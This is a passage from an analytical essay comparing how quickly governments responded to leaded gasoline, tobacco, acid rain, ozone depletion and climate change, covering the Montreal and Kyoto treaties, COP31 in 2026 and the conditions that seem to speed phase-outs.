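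Unlike the American acid rain law, the treaty also had an easy procedure for tightening its schedule. Members can decide to speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds all of them without each parliament having to ratify it. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough.

The treaty's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out, and every country eventually joined. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members. The treaty also restricted imports of products containing CFCs from non-members, and left open the possibility of restricting products made using CFCs but not containing them. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose customers for its refrigerators as well as its chemicals, and a manufacturer had little to gain from moving there.

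Poorer countries objected that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs. But their own use was growing fast, and the treaty would have failed without them. They received extra time and, from the London meeting, a Multilateral Fund through which richer countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026, members meeting in Rwanda approved $695 million for its next replenishment, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the fund would need at least $1.23 billion for 2027 to 2029.

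Part of that money goes towards a problem the phase-out created. Many users replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits them to cutting HFC consumption by 80 percent by 2047.

If the warning came in 1974, the response lag to the treaty was 13 years and the phase-out lag was probably between 23 and 33 years. Production had fallen by more than 80 percent around 1997, and in 2007 Sunstein put the fall in emissions at over 95 percent. KT Press now reports that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

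### The illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s

In 2018 the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that somebody was making CFC-11 again. Countries had declared almost no production since 2010, so the amount in the air should have kept falling at about the same rate. After 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before. Using the tank equation, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

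The Environmental Investigation Agency then approached foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of the factories, to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

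The episode lasted much of a decade but ended without any change to the treaty. Scientists could detect the cheating because they measured the air independently of what governments reported. They have recently estimated that emissions of HFC-23, another greenhouse gas, are also larger than countries report.

### The ozone layer in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was small. The UN's weather agency reports that its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was large, reaching 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, but not deep. NOAA recorded a minimum of 105 Dobson units at the South Pole, compared with the record low of 73 over Antarctica in 1994. The UN's Ozone Secretariat also describes the 2026 hole as less severe than the record-breaking holes of earlier years.

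The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that recovery could be delayed by up to a decade, towards the 2070s, by space debris and by leaks of chemicals used as raw materials, a use the treaty exempts. Treaty members postponed decisions on that exemption at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

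## Why has the response to climate change been slower than the response to ozone loss?

Governments agreed to cut CFCs 13 years after two chemists first warned about them. Climate scientists gave a comparable warning in 1979, and 47 years later the world emits more carbon dioxide than ever. Both problems involve long-lived gases that come from many countries and spread through the whole atmosphere. No country can fix either problem alone, and rich countries did most of the early damage. The main governments were also the same, but the United States pressed for ozone controls while Britain and its neighbours urged delay, and on climate their positions were reversed.

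### Warnings and treaties since 1979

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth sends back towards space, so adding more of it warms the surface. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the effect in 1896, but his paper hardly counts as a warning because he thought a warmer world would be pleasant. A better date for the warning is 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. It added that the oceans would absorb heat and could delay the warming for decades.

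In June 1988, during a heatwave and drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent sure that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. Governments moved quickly at first. That year they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to review the science, and in 1992 they signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, after making sure it contained no numerical limits.

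The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added numerical targets. Industrialised countries promised to bring their emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, while developing countries had no targets. Some of the targets were easy to meet. Russia had to stay at its 1990 level, but its emissions were already 30 percent lower because its economy had collapsed. Germany accepted an 8 percent cut when the closure of East German industry had already reduced its emissions by 10 percent. The American target, a 7 percent cut, would have been hard to meet. Earlier that year the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would harm the economy or exempt developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001.

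Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Negotiators left the targets non-binding partly so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate.

The table shows the flow and the stock at each date. The 2026 figures are projections from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), and the earlier figures are rounded.

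| Year | Event | Fossil CO₂ emissions (billion tonnes) | CO₂ in the air (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 20 | 337 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony | 22 | 351 |
| 1992 | Framework Convention | 23 | 356 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 | 363 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35 | 400 |
| 2026 | Antalya conference | 38.2 | 427.7 |

Before industrialization, the air held about 278 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so about 60 percent of the total increase has come since the Charney report of 1979. The response lag is 11 years if the first binding rule was Finland's small carbon tax of 1990, and 26 years if it was the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005. The phase-out lag has not ended yet.

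### What each treaty offered the United States

Sunstein attributes the American reversal to domestic costs and benefits. For Kyoto, he uses estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer because officials and commentators took those estimates seriously at the time.

| Billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, United States | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal, world | 1,131 | 235 |
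| Kyoto, United States | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto, world | 96 | 338 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because the rows come from different studies. The United States seems to gain more from the Montreal Protocol than the whole world does because the American figure includes deaths up to 2165, while the world figure stops at 2060 and is based on a value of about $1 million for each death from skin cancer.

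The cost of the Kyoto Protocol depended on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would cost the United States $91 billion with worldwide trading, $852 billion with no trading, and $325 billion in the most likely case, which was trading among industrialised countries. They expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it required modest cuts, did nothing about the greenhouse gas already in the air, and left out the countries where emissions were growing fastest.

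If the United States had met its Kyoto target alone, its estimated benefit would have been zero. Cutting CFCs would have left it far ahead even if no other country had acted. Sunstein thinks climate change may well be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by leaving the work to the others, although all would be better off if all did it. He thinks a well-designed treaty that included developing countries could solve it. On these figures Kyoto did not, because Americans would have lost even if every member had complied.

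The expected harm was also uneven. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of its national income, western Europe 2.8 percent, the United States 0.45 percent and China 0.2 percent, while Russia would gain. On these estimates the two largest emitters, the United States and China, would lose little, like the countries whose sulphur blew out to sea.

Sunstein acknowledges a gap in this argument. By these estimates, Montreal was good for both the United States and the world, and Kyoto was bad for both, so a government that cared equally about everyone on Earth would have made the same two choices. To show that Americans were following their own interests, he has to rely on how they argued at the time. The 1987 study that settled the dispute inside the Reagan administration counted domestic effects, and in its 1997 resolution the Senate complained about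 American jobs, trade and energy prices.

### Two replies

In August 2008 the *Environmental Law Reporter* printed a shorter version of Sunstein's article with replies, including *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* by Magraw, a US government official from 1992 to 2001. He thinks cost-benefit figures for Kyoto are too speculative to mean anything, because nobody could say how likely a shutdown of the Gulf Stream was or put a price on a lost culture. He also objects that the figures cover Kyoto as a single deal, when its supporters saw it as a first step. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions, so much of Kyoto's value lay in later treaties, which are not counted in the $12 billion.

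Sunstein could accept most of that, since he claims only that people believed the treaty was a bad deal. Magraw's second objection is harder for him to answer. From what Magraw saw in government, no agreed cost-benefit analysis played a strong part in American climate policy. He points instead to a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration close to the oil industry, and senators who had stopped approving environmental treaties of any kind. The Senate did not approve the Law of the Sea convention even though the military, industry, environmental groups and Presidents Clinton and Bush supported it. Bush reportedly said "It wouldn't be cool" when one of Magraw's staff asked him in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto.

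The Law of the Sea example is good evidence that the Senate could turn down a treaty that cost little. But several of Magraw's reasons concern the Bush administration, which took office more than three years after the 95–0 vote. He also points out that the Senate never rejected Kyoto itself, because no president submitted it, though the 95–0 vote is often mistaken for a rejection.

Orszag and Dinan wrote *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* at the Congressional Budget Office, which Orszag directed. They agree with Sunstein that expected costs and benefits matter, but they doubt that his remedy would work, even using his own numbers. He had suggested a worldwide permit market in which China would receive generous allowances that it could sell. Such a market would lower the total cost of cutting emissions, but it would not change who benefits, because the damage each country avoids depends on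 the world's total emissions, wherever the cuts are made. Every dollar that made the deal better for China would make it worse for the United States.

Orszag and Dinan think the stronger reason for a country like the United States to act is the risk of catastrophe, which the damage estimates mostly hide. Nordhaus and Boyer assumed a small chance that warming would destroy a quarter of the world's income, then converted it into a small, certain loss. A 2 percent chance of losing 25 percent, for example, becomes a certain loss of half a percent. Homeowners, by contrast, buy fire insurance even though the premium is higher than their average loss, because they could not cope with the worst case. Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments could see emission cuts in the same way. The majority in the *Ethyl* case had reasoned similarly about severe but unlikely harms. The senators of 1997 did not,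 so the argument helps explain how the United States might come to support a treaty more than why it stayed out of Kyoto.

### Enforcement, and factories that move abroad

The economist Scott Barrett compared the two treaties before Sunstein did, in *Montreal versus Kyoto* (1999), and reached similar conclusions. According to Sunstein, Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and on leakage, the movement of polluting activity from countries inside a treaty to countries outside it.

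Suppose a country taxes its steelworks and their emissions fall by 10 million tonnes. If some of its customers switch to foreign steel, and making that steel emits 3 million tonnes, global emissions fall by only 7 million. If the foreign mills burn twice as much coal per tonne of steel, the reduction is 4 million. This effect, called leakage, can also happen without any factory moving. When one group of countries burns less oil, the world price drops, and everyone else can afford to burn more. The prospect of leakage gives companies a strong argument against their country acting first, whether or not much would occur.

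The Montreal Protocol's trade limits dealt with both problems, since a country outside the treaty lost its customers in member countries. Kyoto had no trade penalties. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they were 24 percent above that level by 2003, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving. Even without trade penalties, the 15 European Union countries that shared a joint target met it, helped by the recession that began in 2008, although Sunstein had expected most EU members to miss their targets.

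Trade limits are harder to design for carbon than for CFCs. Customs officers can look for CFCs in a refrigerator, but almost every product takes some fossil fuel to make, and the amount depends on the factory. From 2026, a European Union levy charges importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. Many developing countries regard the levy as a trade barrier and complained about it at this year's climate conference, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

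### Fossil fuels run through the whole economy

Even with better enforcement, governments would have been asking for much more than they did with CFCs. Burning fossil fuels produces well over 95 percent of American carbon dioxide emissions, and it heats homes, moves goods and makes steel. Giving up CFC sprays had cost Americans little, but in mid-2000s polls, strong majorities opposed higher taxes on gasoline and electricity to slow climate change. Americans also ranked climate change ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer. Sunstein adds that people could picture the ozone hole and already feared skin cancer, while climate change had produced nothing comparable.

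The producers were different too. A handful of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could afford to give them up and sell replacements. A coal company has only coal to sell, and its skills are of little use for making solar panels. Governments own the companies that pump more than half of the world's oil, and some depend on the income far more than Britain ever depended on tobacco duty. Some oil and coal companies also paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled, as cigarette makers had done.

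For decades the substitutes were also expensive. In 1997 a government that wanted to replace coal could turn to nuclear power, which was costly and often unpopular; hydroelectric dams, which need suitable rivers; or solar panels, which were still too expensive for widespread use.

### Cheap solar power and record emissions

Substitutes for fossil fuels are no longer expensive. Since 2010, the cost of electricity has fallen by about 90 percent for new solar farms and about 70 percent for onshore wind, and battery packs have become about 90 percent cheaper. Emissions are still not falling, which suggests that price was not the main obstacle.

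Total carbon dioxide emissions have nearly stopped growing. They rose by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent a year in the decade before. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Half of the emissions avoided this way are in China. Part of the slowdown also comes from lower emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use, which were about 21 percent below those of the previous decade.

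Emissions still rise if clean energy covers only two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Suppose a country needs 30 more units of electricity each year, and new solar and wind farms supply 20 of them. Coal plants supply the other 10, so the country burns more coal every year even while it builds clean power at a record pace. If the new farms supplied 40 units, coal use would start to fall immediately. Corinne Le Quéré, who led the analysis of clean energy published alongside the 2026 carbon budget, thinks global emissions could start to fall within a few years if clean energy growth accelerates further.

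Existing equipment slows the switch away from fossil fuels. Cheap solar power discourages new coal plants long before it closes old ones, because a plant that is already paid for only has to cover fuel and upkeep. Steelmakers, cement works and airlines still have no cheap alternative. The policies have differed too. Members of the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, while most governments have subsidised clean energy without limiting coal, oil or gas. Clean energy can therefore grow for years alongside the fuels it was supposed to replace.

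The small fall in fossil emissions projected for 2026 could mislead, because most of it comes from oil, after the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed up prices. The Global Carbon Project expects a fall of 0.4 percent, with a range from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 38.4 billion tonnes. Coal emissions are still rising slightly, and India's total is up 4.4 percent. With land use included, global emissions reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes, because dry weather has fed peat fires and damaged forests in south-east Asia. At that rate, the world will take less than four years to emit the 150 billion tonnes that remain before warming reaches 1.5°C.

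The UN's latest Emissions Gap Report compares governments' plans with the cuts needed to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall 18 percent below their 2025 level by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. According to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), the planned measures would cut them by at most 8 percent by 2030 and 15 percent by 2035, even if every country carried them out.

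### Antalya, and the American withdrawal

In November 2026 the members of the 1992 convention met in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31, their 31st annual conference. They had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, and much of the argument was about whether to repeat that. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels but kept references to capturing and storing carbon dioxide, which opponents saw as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept it (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026), and the conference ended about 50 hours late without an overall agreement.

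People disagree about who was to blame for the outcome of the COP31 climate talks in Antalya. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group of countries blocked any wording on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out when many poorer countries were ready to sign. Both accounts may be true, because the climate convention works by consensus and either side could block the other. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, can tighten their cuts by a two-thirds vote. The Antalya delegates also failed to agree on a proposal about how they make decisions.

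Around 80 countries went ahead without the others and signed a pledge that electricity should supply 35 percent of the world's final energy use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, like the targets under the Paris Agreement.

In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time, and the White House announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved easily. Sunstein predicted in 2007 that China was unlikely to make significant cuts unless the United States took part. China's emissions may now be levelling off anyway, with a projected fall of 0.9 percent this year, although much of that fall comes from the oil shock. This still fits fairly well with his broader argument that countries cut emissions when doing so benefits them, because China earns money from selling solar panels and electric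 cars and imports less oil when it uses them at home. American emissions are also likely to fall this year, by 1.3 percent, mainly because power companies are burning less coal after a cold winter and expensive gas pushed up its use in 2025.

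## Which conditions separate the quick responses from the slow ones?

The time to phase-out separates the quick responses from the slow ones better than the time to the first binding rule. Four of the five hazards had a binding rule within 26 years, and only leaded gasoline took much longer. Climate change even looks like one of the quicker responses by that measure, since Finland taxed carbon 11 years after the Charney report, while governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The phase-out lags differ more. CFC emissions had fallen by about 90 percent after 23 to 33 years, and American sulphur emissions after 43 to 54. Lead took 61 years, and carbon dioxide emissions are still near their peak after 47.

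The table lists these dates alongside eight conditions that might explain them. The ratings cover the years between the warning and the first major rule and are based on what people could have known at the time. For lead and tobacco, they describe the United States, and for the three hazards that cross borders, they describe the countries whose decisions mattered most.

| | Leaded gasoline | Tobacco | Acid rain | Ozone loss | Climate change |
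|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 1925 | 1950 | 1967 | 1974 | 1979 |
| Response lag (years) | 48 | 21–25 | 16 (West Germany), 23 (US) | 4 (US sprays), 13 (treaty) | 11 (Finland), 26 (Kyoto) |
| Phase-out lag (years) | 61 | Over 54 | 43–54 (US) | 23–33 | Over 47 |
| Direct measure of exposure | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear attribution | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Harm voters fear for themselves | No | Partly | West Germany yes, US no | Yes | No |
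| Cheap substitute | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Net gain to the leading country acting alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Triggering event | Yes | No | West Germany yes, US no | Yes | Partly |
| Institutions ready to act | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

### Ratings that could be disputed

The most important choice is the warning date for lead. If we count from Patterson's 1965 paper, lead's phase-out lag is 21 years, the shortest in the table. Henderson's 1925 speech seems the better starting point, because the Surgeon General took the danger seriously enough to call a conference, and the expert committee that followed also cautioned about long exposure.

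Lead gets only "partly" for measurement because Kehoe could measure it in blood but had no clean baseline, since everyone he tested had already absorbed some. Attribution is harder to rate, because people disagreed about what would count as proof. According to *Environment and cancer*, many scientists in the 1950s dismissed the evidence on smoking as "only statistical" because nobody had run a randomised trial. Tobacco still gets a "yes", since Cornfield had answered the main rival explanation by 1959 and an official committee accepted the link in 1964. For CFCs, chemists understood the reactions in 1974, but researchers confirmed the cause of the Antarctic hole only after governments had signed the treaty. There was good evidence that acid rain harmed fish, but poor evidence that it harmed forests. For climate, the physics was clear by 1979, but scientists took longer to separate the warming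 from natural variation.

Smokers feared cancer, but many expected other people to get it. Olson (2016), in *Missing the Slow Train*, counts this optimism among the mental habits that keep people from noticing slow problems. He describes smokers who told themselves they smoked less than other people, or that exercise would protect them. The lead deaths of 1924 were also frightening, but they happened inside factories and refineries, so motorists had little reason to fear for themselves.

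A substitute counts as cheap here if users could have switched to it before the rule without much cost or trouble. Lead gets a "yes" because of alcohol, which *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, describes as equally effective. Alcohol cost more than lead, so a sceptic could lower this rating to "partly". CFCs had good substitutes in spray cans but not yet in refrigerators. Power stations could burn low-sulphur coal, but it became cheap in the American Midwest only after railway rates fell.

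In the producer ratings, a producer is whoever made the harmful substance. A few firms made lead additives, although many refiners blended them into gasoline. Sulphur came from thousands of boilers.

Later estimates of the lives saved would change acid rain's rating for national gain from "no" to a clear "yes". Officials in the countries that exported acid rain expected most of the benefit of cleaner chimneys to go abroad, and American economists around 1990 expected costs and benefits to be about equal. Nobody had a good estimate for lead or tobacco at the time either, and those are rated "yes" only because most of the harm stayed at home.

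Tobacco had alarming news stories and the famous 1964 report, but no sudden event. Climate had the 1988 heatwave, which drew attention but did not lead to binding cuts. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) reports mixed evidence on whether extreme weather raises concern about the climate, and even less clear evidence that it changes policy. The "yes" for ozone under institutions is the most generous rating in the table, because although the UN was already running negotiations in the early 1980s, no international body could order anyone to stop making CFCs.

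### The same fuel in 1925 and 1973

The United States kept leaded gasoline in 1925 even though it had a triggering event, a substitute, very few producers and a harm that stayed mostly inside its borders. By 1973 the event was long forgotten and the other three conditions were much the same, so these conditions can't explain why the EPA acted then.

Three things had changed. Patterson had measured lead without industry money. The Clean Air Act had let the EPA regulate fuel additives without proof of actual harm. Carmakers also needed lead-free fuel for their catalytic converters. After the EPA issued its rule, lead emissions fell by about 90 percent in 13 years. We can't tell from the history which change mattered most, but the health rule probably affected the speed of the phase-out more than the outcome, since converters alone would eventually have ended the use of lead in fuel.

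### Lead and tobacco

Lead and tobacco are useful to compare because in both cases a few companies sold the product, paid for research and asked for more proof. In both cases, too, most of the benefit of government action would have stayed in the country that acted.

The evidence against cigarettes was much better than the evidence against lead and came much earlier. Doll and Hill published in 1950, while the first convincing evidence that fairly low lead exposure reduces IQ dates from 1979. Lead had nearly gone by 1986, but American cigarette consumption per person was still 42 percent of its peak in 2004, 54 years after Doll and Hill's warning. This suggests that clear attribution was not the main thing governments needed in order to act.

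The most likely reason the response to leaded gasoline was faster than the response to cigarettes is that drivers had a substitute they would accept and smokers did not. The comparison is imperfect because cigarettes are unusual in being addictive. The EPA could also limit lead under an existing law, while no American agency had similar power over cigarettes at the time.

### Ozone and climate

Comparing ozone loss with climate change can't show how much each condition contributed to the speed of the response. The gases behind both hazards mix through the whole atmosphere, and scientists measured both accurately, so measurement can't explain the difference in speed. But the hazards differ on almost everything else at once. Ozone loss frightened voters, involved only a handful of producers, came to light through a dramatic discovery, and gave the United States a large gain from acting alone.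 Climate change had none of these features to the same degree.

Dugoua found that most of the research on CFC substitutes came after the treaty, so governments can't have gone to Montreal because they had a finished substitute for refrigerators. They had a list of promising molecules. Substitutes did affect policy later. West Germany decided to phase out CFCs by 1995 after its government concluded that alternatives were close to commercial use for nearly all applications, according to a note in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*. The first limit therefore led to the research that made a stricter limit acceptable.

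The order was different for climate. Subsidies helped make clean energy cheap, so here too the substitute is partly a result of policy, but most governments did not limit fossil fuels. A cheap substitute seems to help most when a rule also limits the product it replaces.

### Acid rain in Europe and the United States

The pollutant, the technology and most of the science were the same on both sides of the Atlantic. West Germany ordered deep cuts in 1983, and the United States passed its law in 1990. Britain stayed out of the 1985 protocol because Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled its environment department, which was willing to sign. According to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, Britain also objected to measuring the cut from 1980, because it would have easily met a target measured from the early 1970s.

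West Germany stood out because its people feared for their own forests. Americans had no such scare, and their law followed a new president, a trading plan that lowered the expected cost, and ten years of argument between regions. A triggering event and personal fear probably brought the German rule forward by some years, but the United States passed its law without either.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta built a general theory on contrasts like this one. They classify each country by how badly the pollution damages it and how much the cuts would cost relative to the size of its economy. A badly damaged country with low costs, which they call a pusher, should demand strict rules. A country with little damage and high costs, which they call a dragger, should resist them. Bystanders, which have little damage and low costs, and intermediates, which have heavy damage and high costs, should want something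 in between.

The scheme fits the United States poorly, classing it as an intermediate although it pressed for ozone controls like a pusher and resisted climate controls like a dragger. The scheme better explains why poor countries disagree with each other. Most developing countries doubted the need to act on climate change, but small island nations, which risk losing land to the sea, did not.

*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) reviewed how well the theory had predicted countries' positions. It was largely right on ozone, but on acid rain it explained only the pushers, while most other countries were passive whatever their category. Rowlands applied the theory to 24 countries' climate policies and found that 11 behaved as predicted. This is weak support, since random guessing among his three kinds of response would have got about eight right. A separate study based on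 interviews in five industrialised countries found that individual political leaders had been decisive in Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, sometimes regardless of damage or cost.

The theory better explains why a country changes its position. Cheaper technology or a new belief about damage can turn a dragger into a supporter, even if the belief later proves exaggerated, as it did with the German forests. The theory covers bargaining between governments, so it doesn't apply directly to lead or tobacco. But one can ask the same two questions about groups inside a country, where the people who suffer the damage often aren't the ones who pay for the cuts.

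### Kingdon's three streams

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta explain which countries want a rule, but not why those countries get it in a particular year. The American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that run more or less separately. In the first, officials become aware of problems. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anybody wants them. In the third, elections, interest groups and the public mood change the politics. A new policy becomes likely when someone joins all three during a short opening, which Kingdon called a policy window.

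The Montreal Protocol fits this account well. Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted draft controls on CFCs to a UN working group in 1983, and governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985. Scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole two months later, although AI Impacts lists the convention among the discovery's results. So when the public became alarmed, diplomats already had a forum and a draft, and within a year DuPont had stopped opposing limits.

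In 1925 the public was alarmed about leaded gasoline, but no agency had the legal power to regulate it, and the company insisted that no alternative existed. The chance to act ended seven months later, when a committee reported. In 1988 the heatwave made climate change urgent, but governments had no affordable way to replace fossil fuels. They set up a scientific panel and then signed a convention without numerical limits on emissions.

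These openings close partly because people lose interest. Olson uses the political scientist Anthony Downs's "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, expects a quick solution, learns what the solution would require and turns to something else. In the 1960s, 93 percent of *New York Times* stories about population growth treated it as an important danger, but by the early 1980s the subject had almost disappeared from the paper. In 2010 the paper ran no lead story on climate change.

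Kingdon's account is hard to disprove, because a historian looking back at any law can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political change that preceded it. The account is more useful as advice, since it implies that a rule should be ready before the event that makes people want one.

### Which conditions look necessary

Every time exposure or emissions fell by about 90 percent, an institution had legal power over the product and users had a substitute they could accept. No other condition was present every time.

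Legal power is partly a requirement by definition, since nobody can make a binding rule without it. The cases differed in whether that power came before or after the warning. The EPA was able to limit lead within a few years of getting the legal power to do so, while the United States needed a new statute for acid rain and took 23 years to pass one. When later health evidence justified a lower cap on sulphur, regulators again had to wait for Congress or risk defeat in court.

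A phase-out seems to require a substitute, but governments made their first rules on tobacco and climate without one. The substitute also doesn't have to be ready when the rule is made. CFC producers had only candidates in 1987, and the rule led them to turn those into products. Governments that wait for a cheap substitute before setting any limit may therefore be waiting for something the limit would have produced.

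Several other conditions look helpful rather than necessary:

- Personal fear speeded the response to ozone loss and to acid rain in West Germany, and the American acid rain law passed without much of it.
- A triggering event helped when a proposal was ready, and the deaths of 1924 brought only bans that soon lapsed.
- Clear attribution came late for lead and early for tobacco, the opposite of what one would expect if it decided the outcome.

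Producers seem better able to get what they want when there are few of them. Lead and tobacco companies were few enough to organise a long defence. DuPont and the other CFC producers were also few, and once they expected to profit from replacements, they could switch quickly.

Climate change and Britain's position on acid rain suggest that when pollution crosses borders, it matters a great deal whether a country gains by acting alone. Within one country, that gain is clearly not enough to produce a quick response, because it was present for both lead and tobacco. The European Environment Agency's first volume, published in 2001, gave a plausible reason: the costs of prevention are tangible, come soon and fall on identifiable people, while the harm from failing to act comes later and is spread widely. In the case of lead, refiners knew what the 1973 rule would cost them, but no parent could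 have known that lead had taken three points off a child's IQ.

The table can't show whether measurement speeds up a response, because all five hazards had some measure of exposure. That may be why they are famous, since people are unlikely to write the history of a hazard that nobody measured. Good measurement did matter after the rules took effect, when blood surveys showed that the lead limits were working and air monitoring revealed illegal CFC-11 emissions.

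### Five cases and eight conditions

Conclusions drawn from this table are unlikely to be robust, because it has eight conditions and only five cases. Eight conditions that can each be present or absent allow 256 combinations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta made the same criticism of an earlier comparison of British and German acid rain policy, which had far more explanatory factors than cases. Adding more conditions would make the table look more thorough but its conclusions less reliable.

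The conditions also tend to occur together. A few large chemical companies made CFCs and were able to develop replacements, so it is hard to tell whether the small number of producers or their skill mattered. Anyone rating the cases today also knows how they ended, and may be tempted to describe institutions as ready wherever they succeeded. The ozone rating is the most open to this criticism.

A larger collection of cases doesn't solve the problem if every case has the same outcome. All 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume concern hazards that governments neglected, so they can show what neglect looks like but not what distinguishes it from a prompt response.

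Olson and Rejeski's claim that acid rain and ozone loss emerged fairly rapidly is a more awkward objection, because it would mean that the two best successes were not slow hazards. The claim seems wrong physically, since both kinds of pollution had built up for decades before the public noticed them. But Olson and Rejeski are right that the public discovered both problems quickly, and that may explain why governments acted.

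According to Olson, Rejeski has also suggested that changes slower than about 2 or 3 percent a year escape political attention. Tobacco is a counterexample. Lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose by about 11 percent a year between 1922 and 1947, and cigarette consumption per American rose by about 7 percent a year between 1900 and 1963. The response was slow because of the decades between smoking and disease, and because of disagreement about the cause.

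Removing acid rain and ozone from the table, as the objection implies, would eliminate most of the evidence that fear and triggering events help, since it came from those two cases. The evidence on legal power and substitutes would remain, because it also comes from lead, which was clearly not a sudden hazard, and from the contrast with tobacco. Defining slow hazards as those that people notice slowly would avoid the problem, but would by definition exclude every success.

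### Asbestos, PFAS and antibiotic resistance

Asbestos tests whether attribution, institutions and a national gain are enough without the other conditions. Commercial mining began in 1878. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the sharp dust was injuring people, according to the European Environment Agency. French inspectors counted 16 deaths in the first five years of one textile factory, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001). Britain made its first rules on asbestos dust in factories in 1931 and decided to ban white asbestos, the last main type still in use, in 1998. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* opens with a 1934 remark by Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector, that opportunities for prevention had been "badly missed".

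Britain had an inspectorate, asbestos dust that could be measured, few producers and harm that fell within its own borders. But the public was not frightened, because the early victims were factory workers, and no other cheap material resisted fire as well. The tobacco case supports the same conclusion about substitutes. The British case also shows that officials who can see a hazard may still lack the power or the will to stop it.

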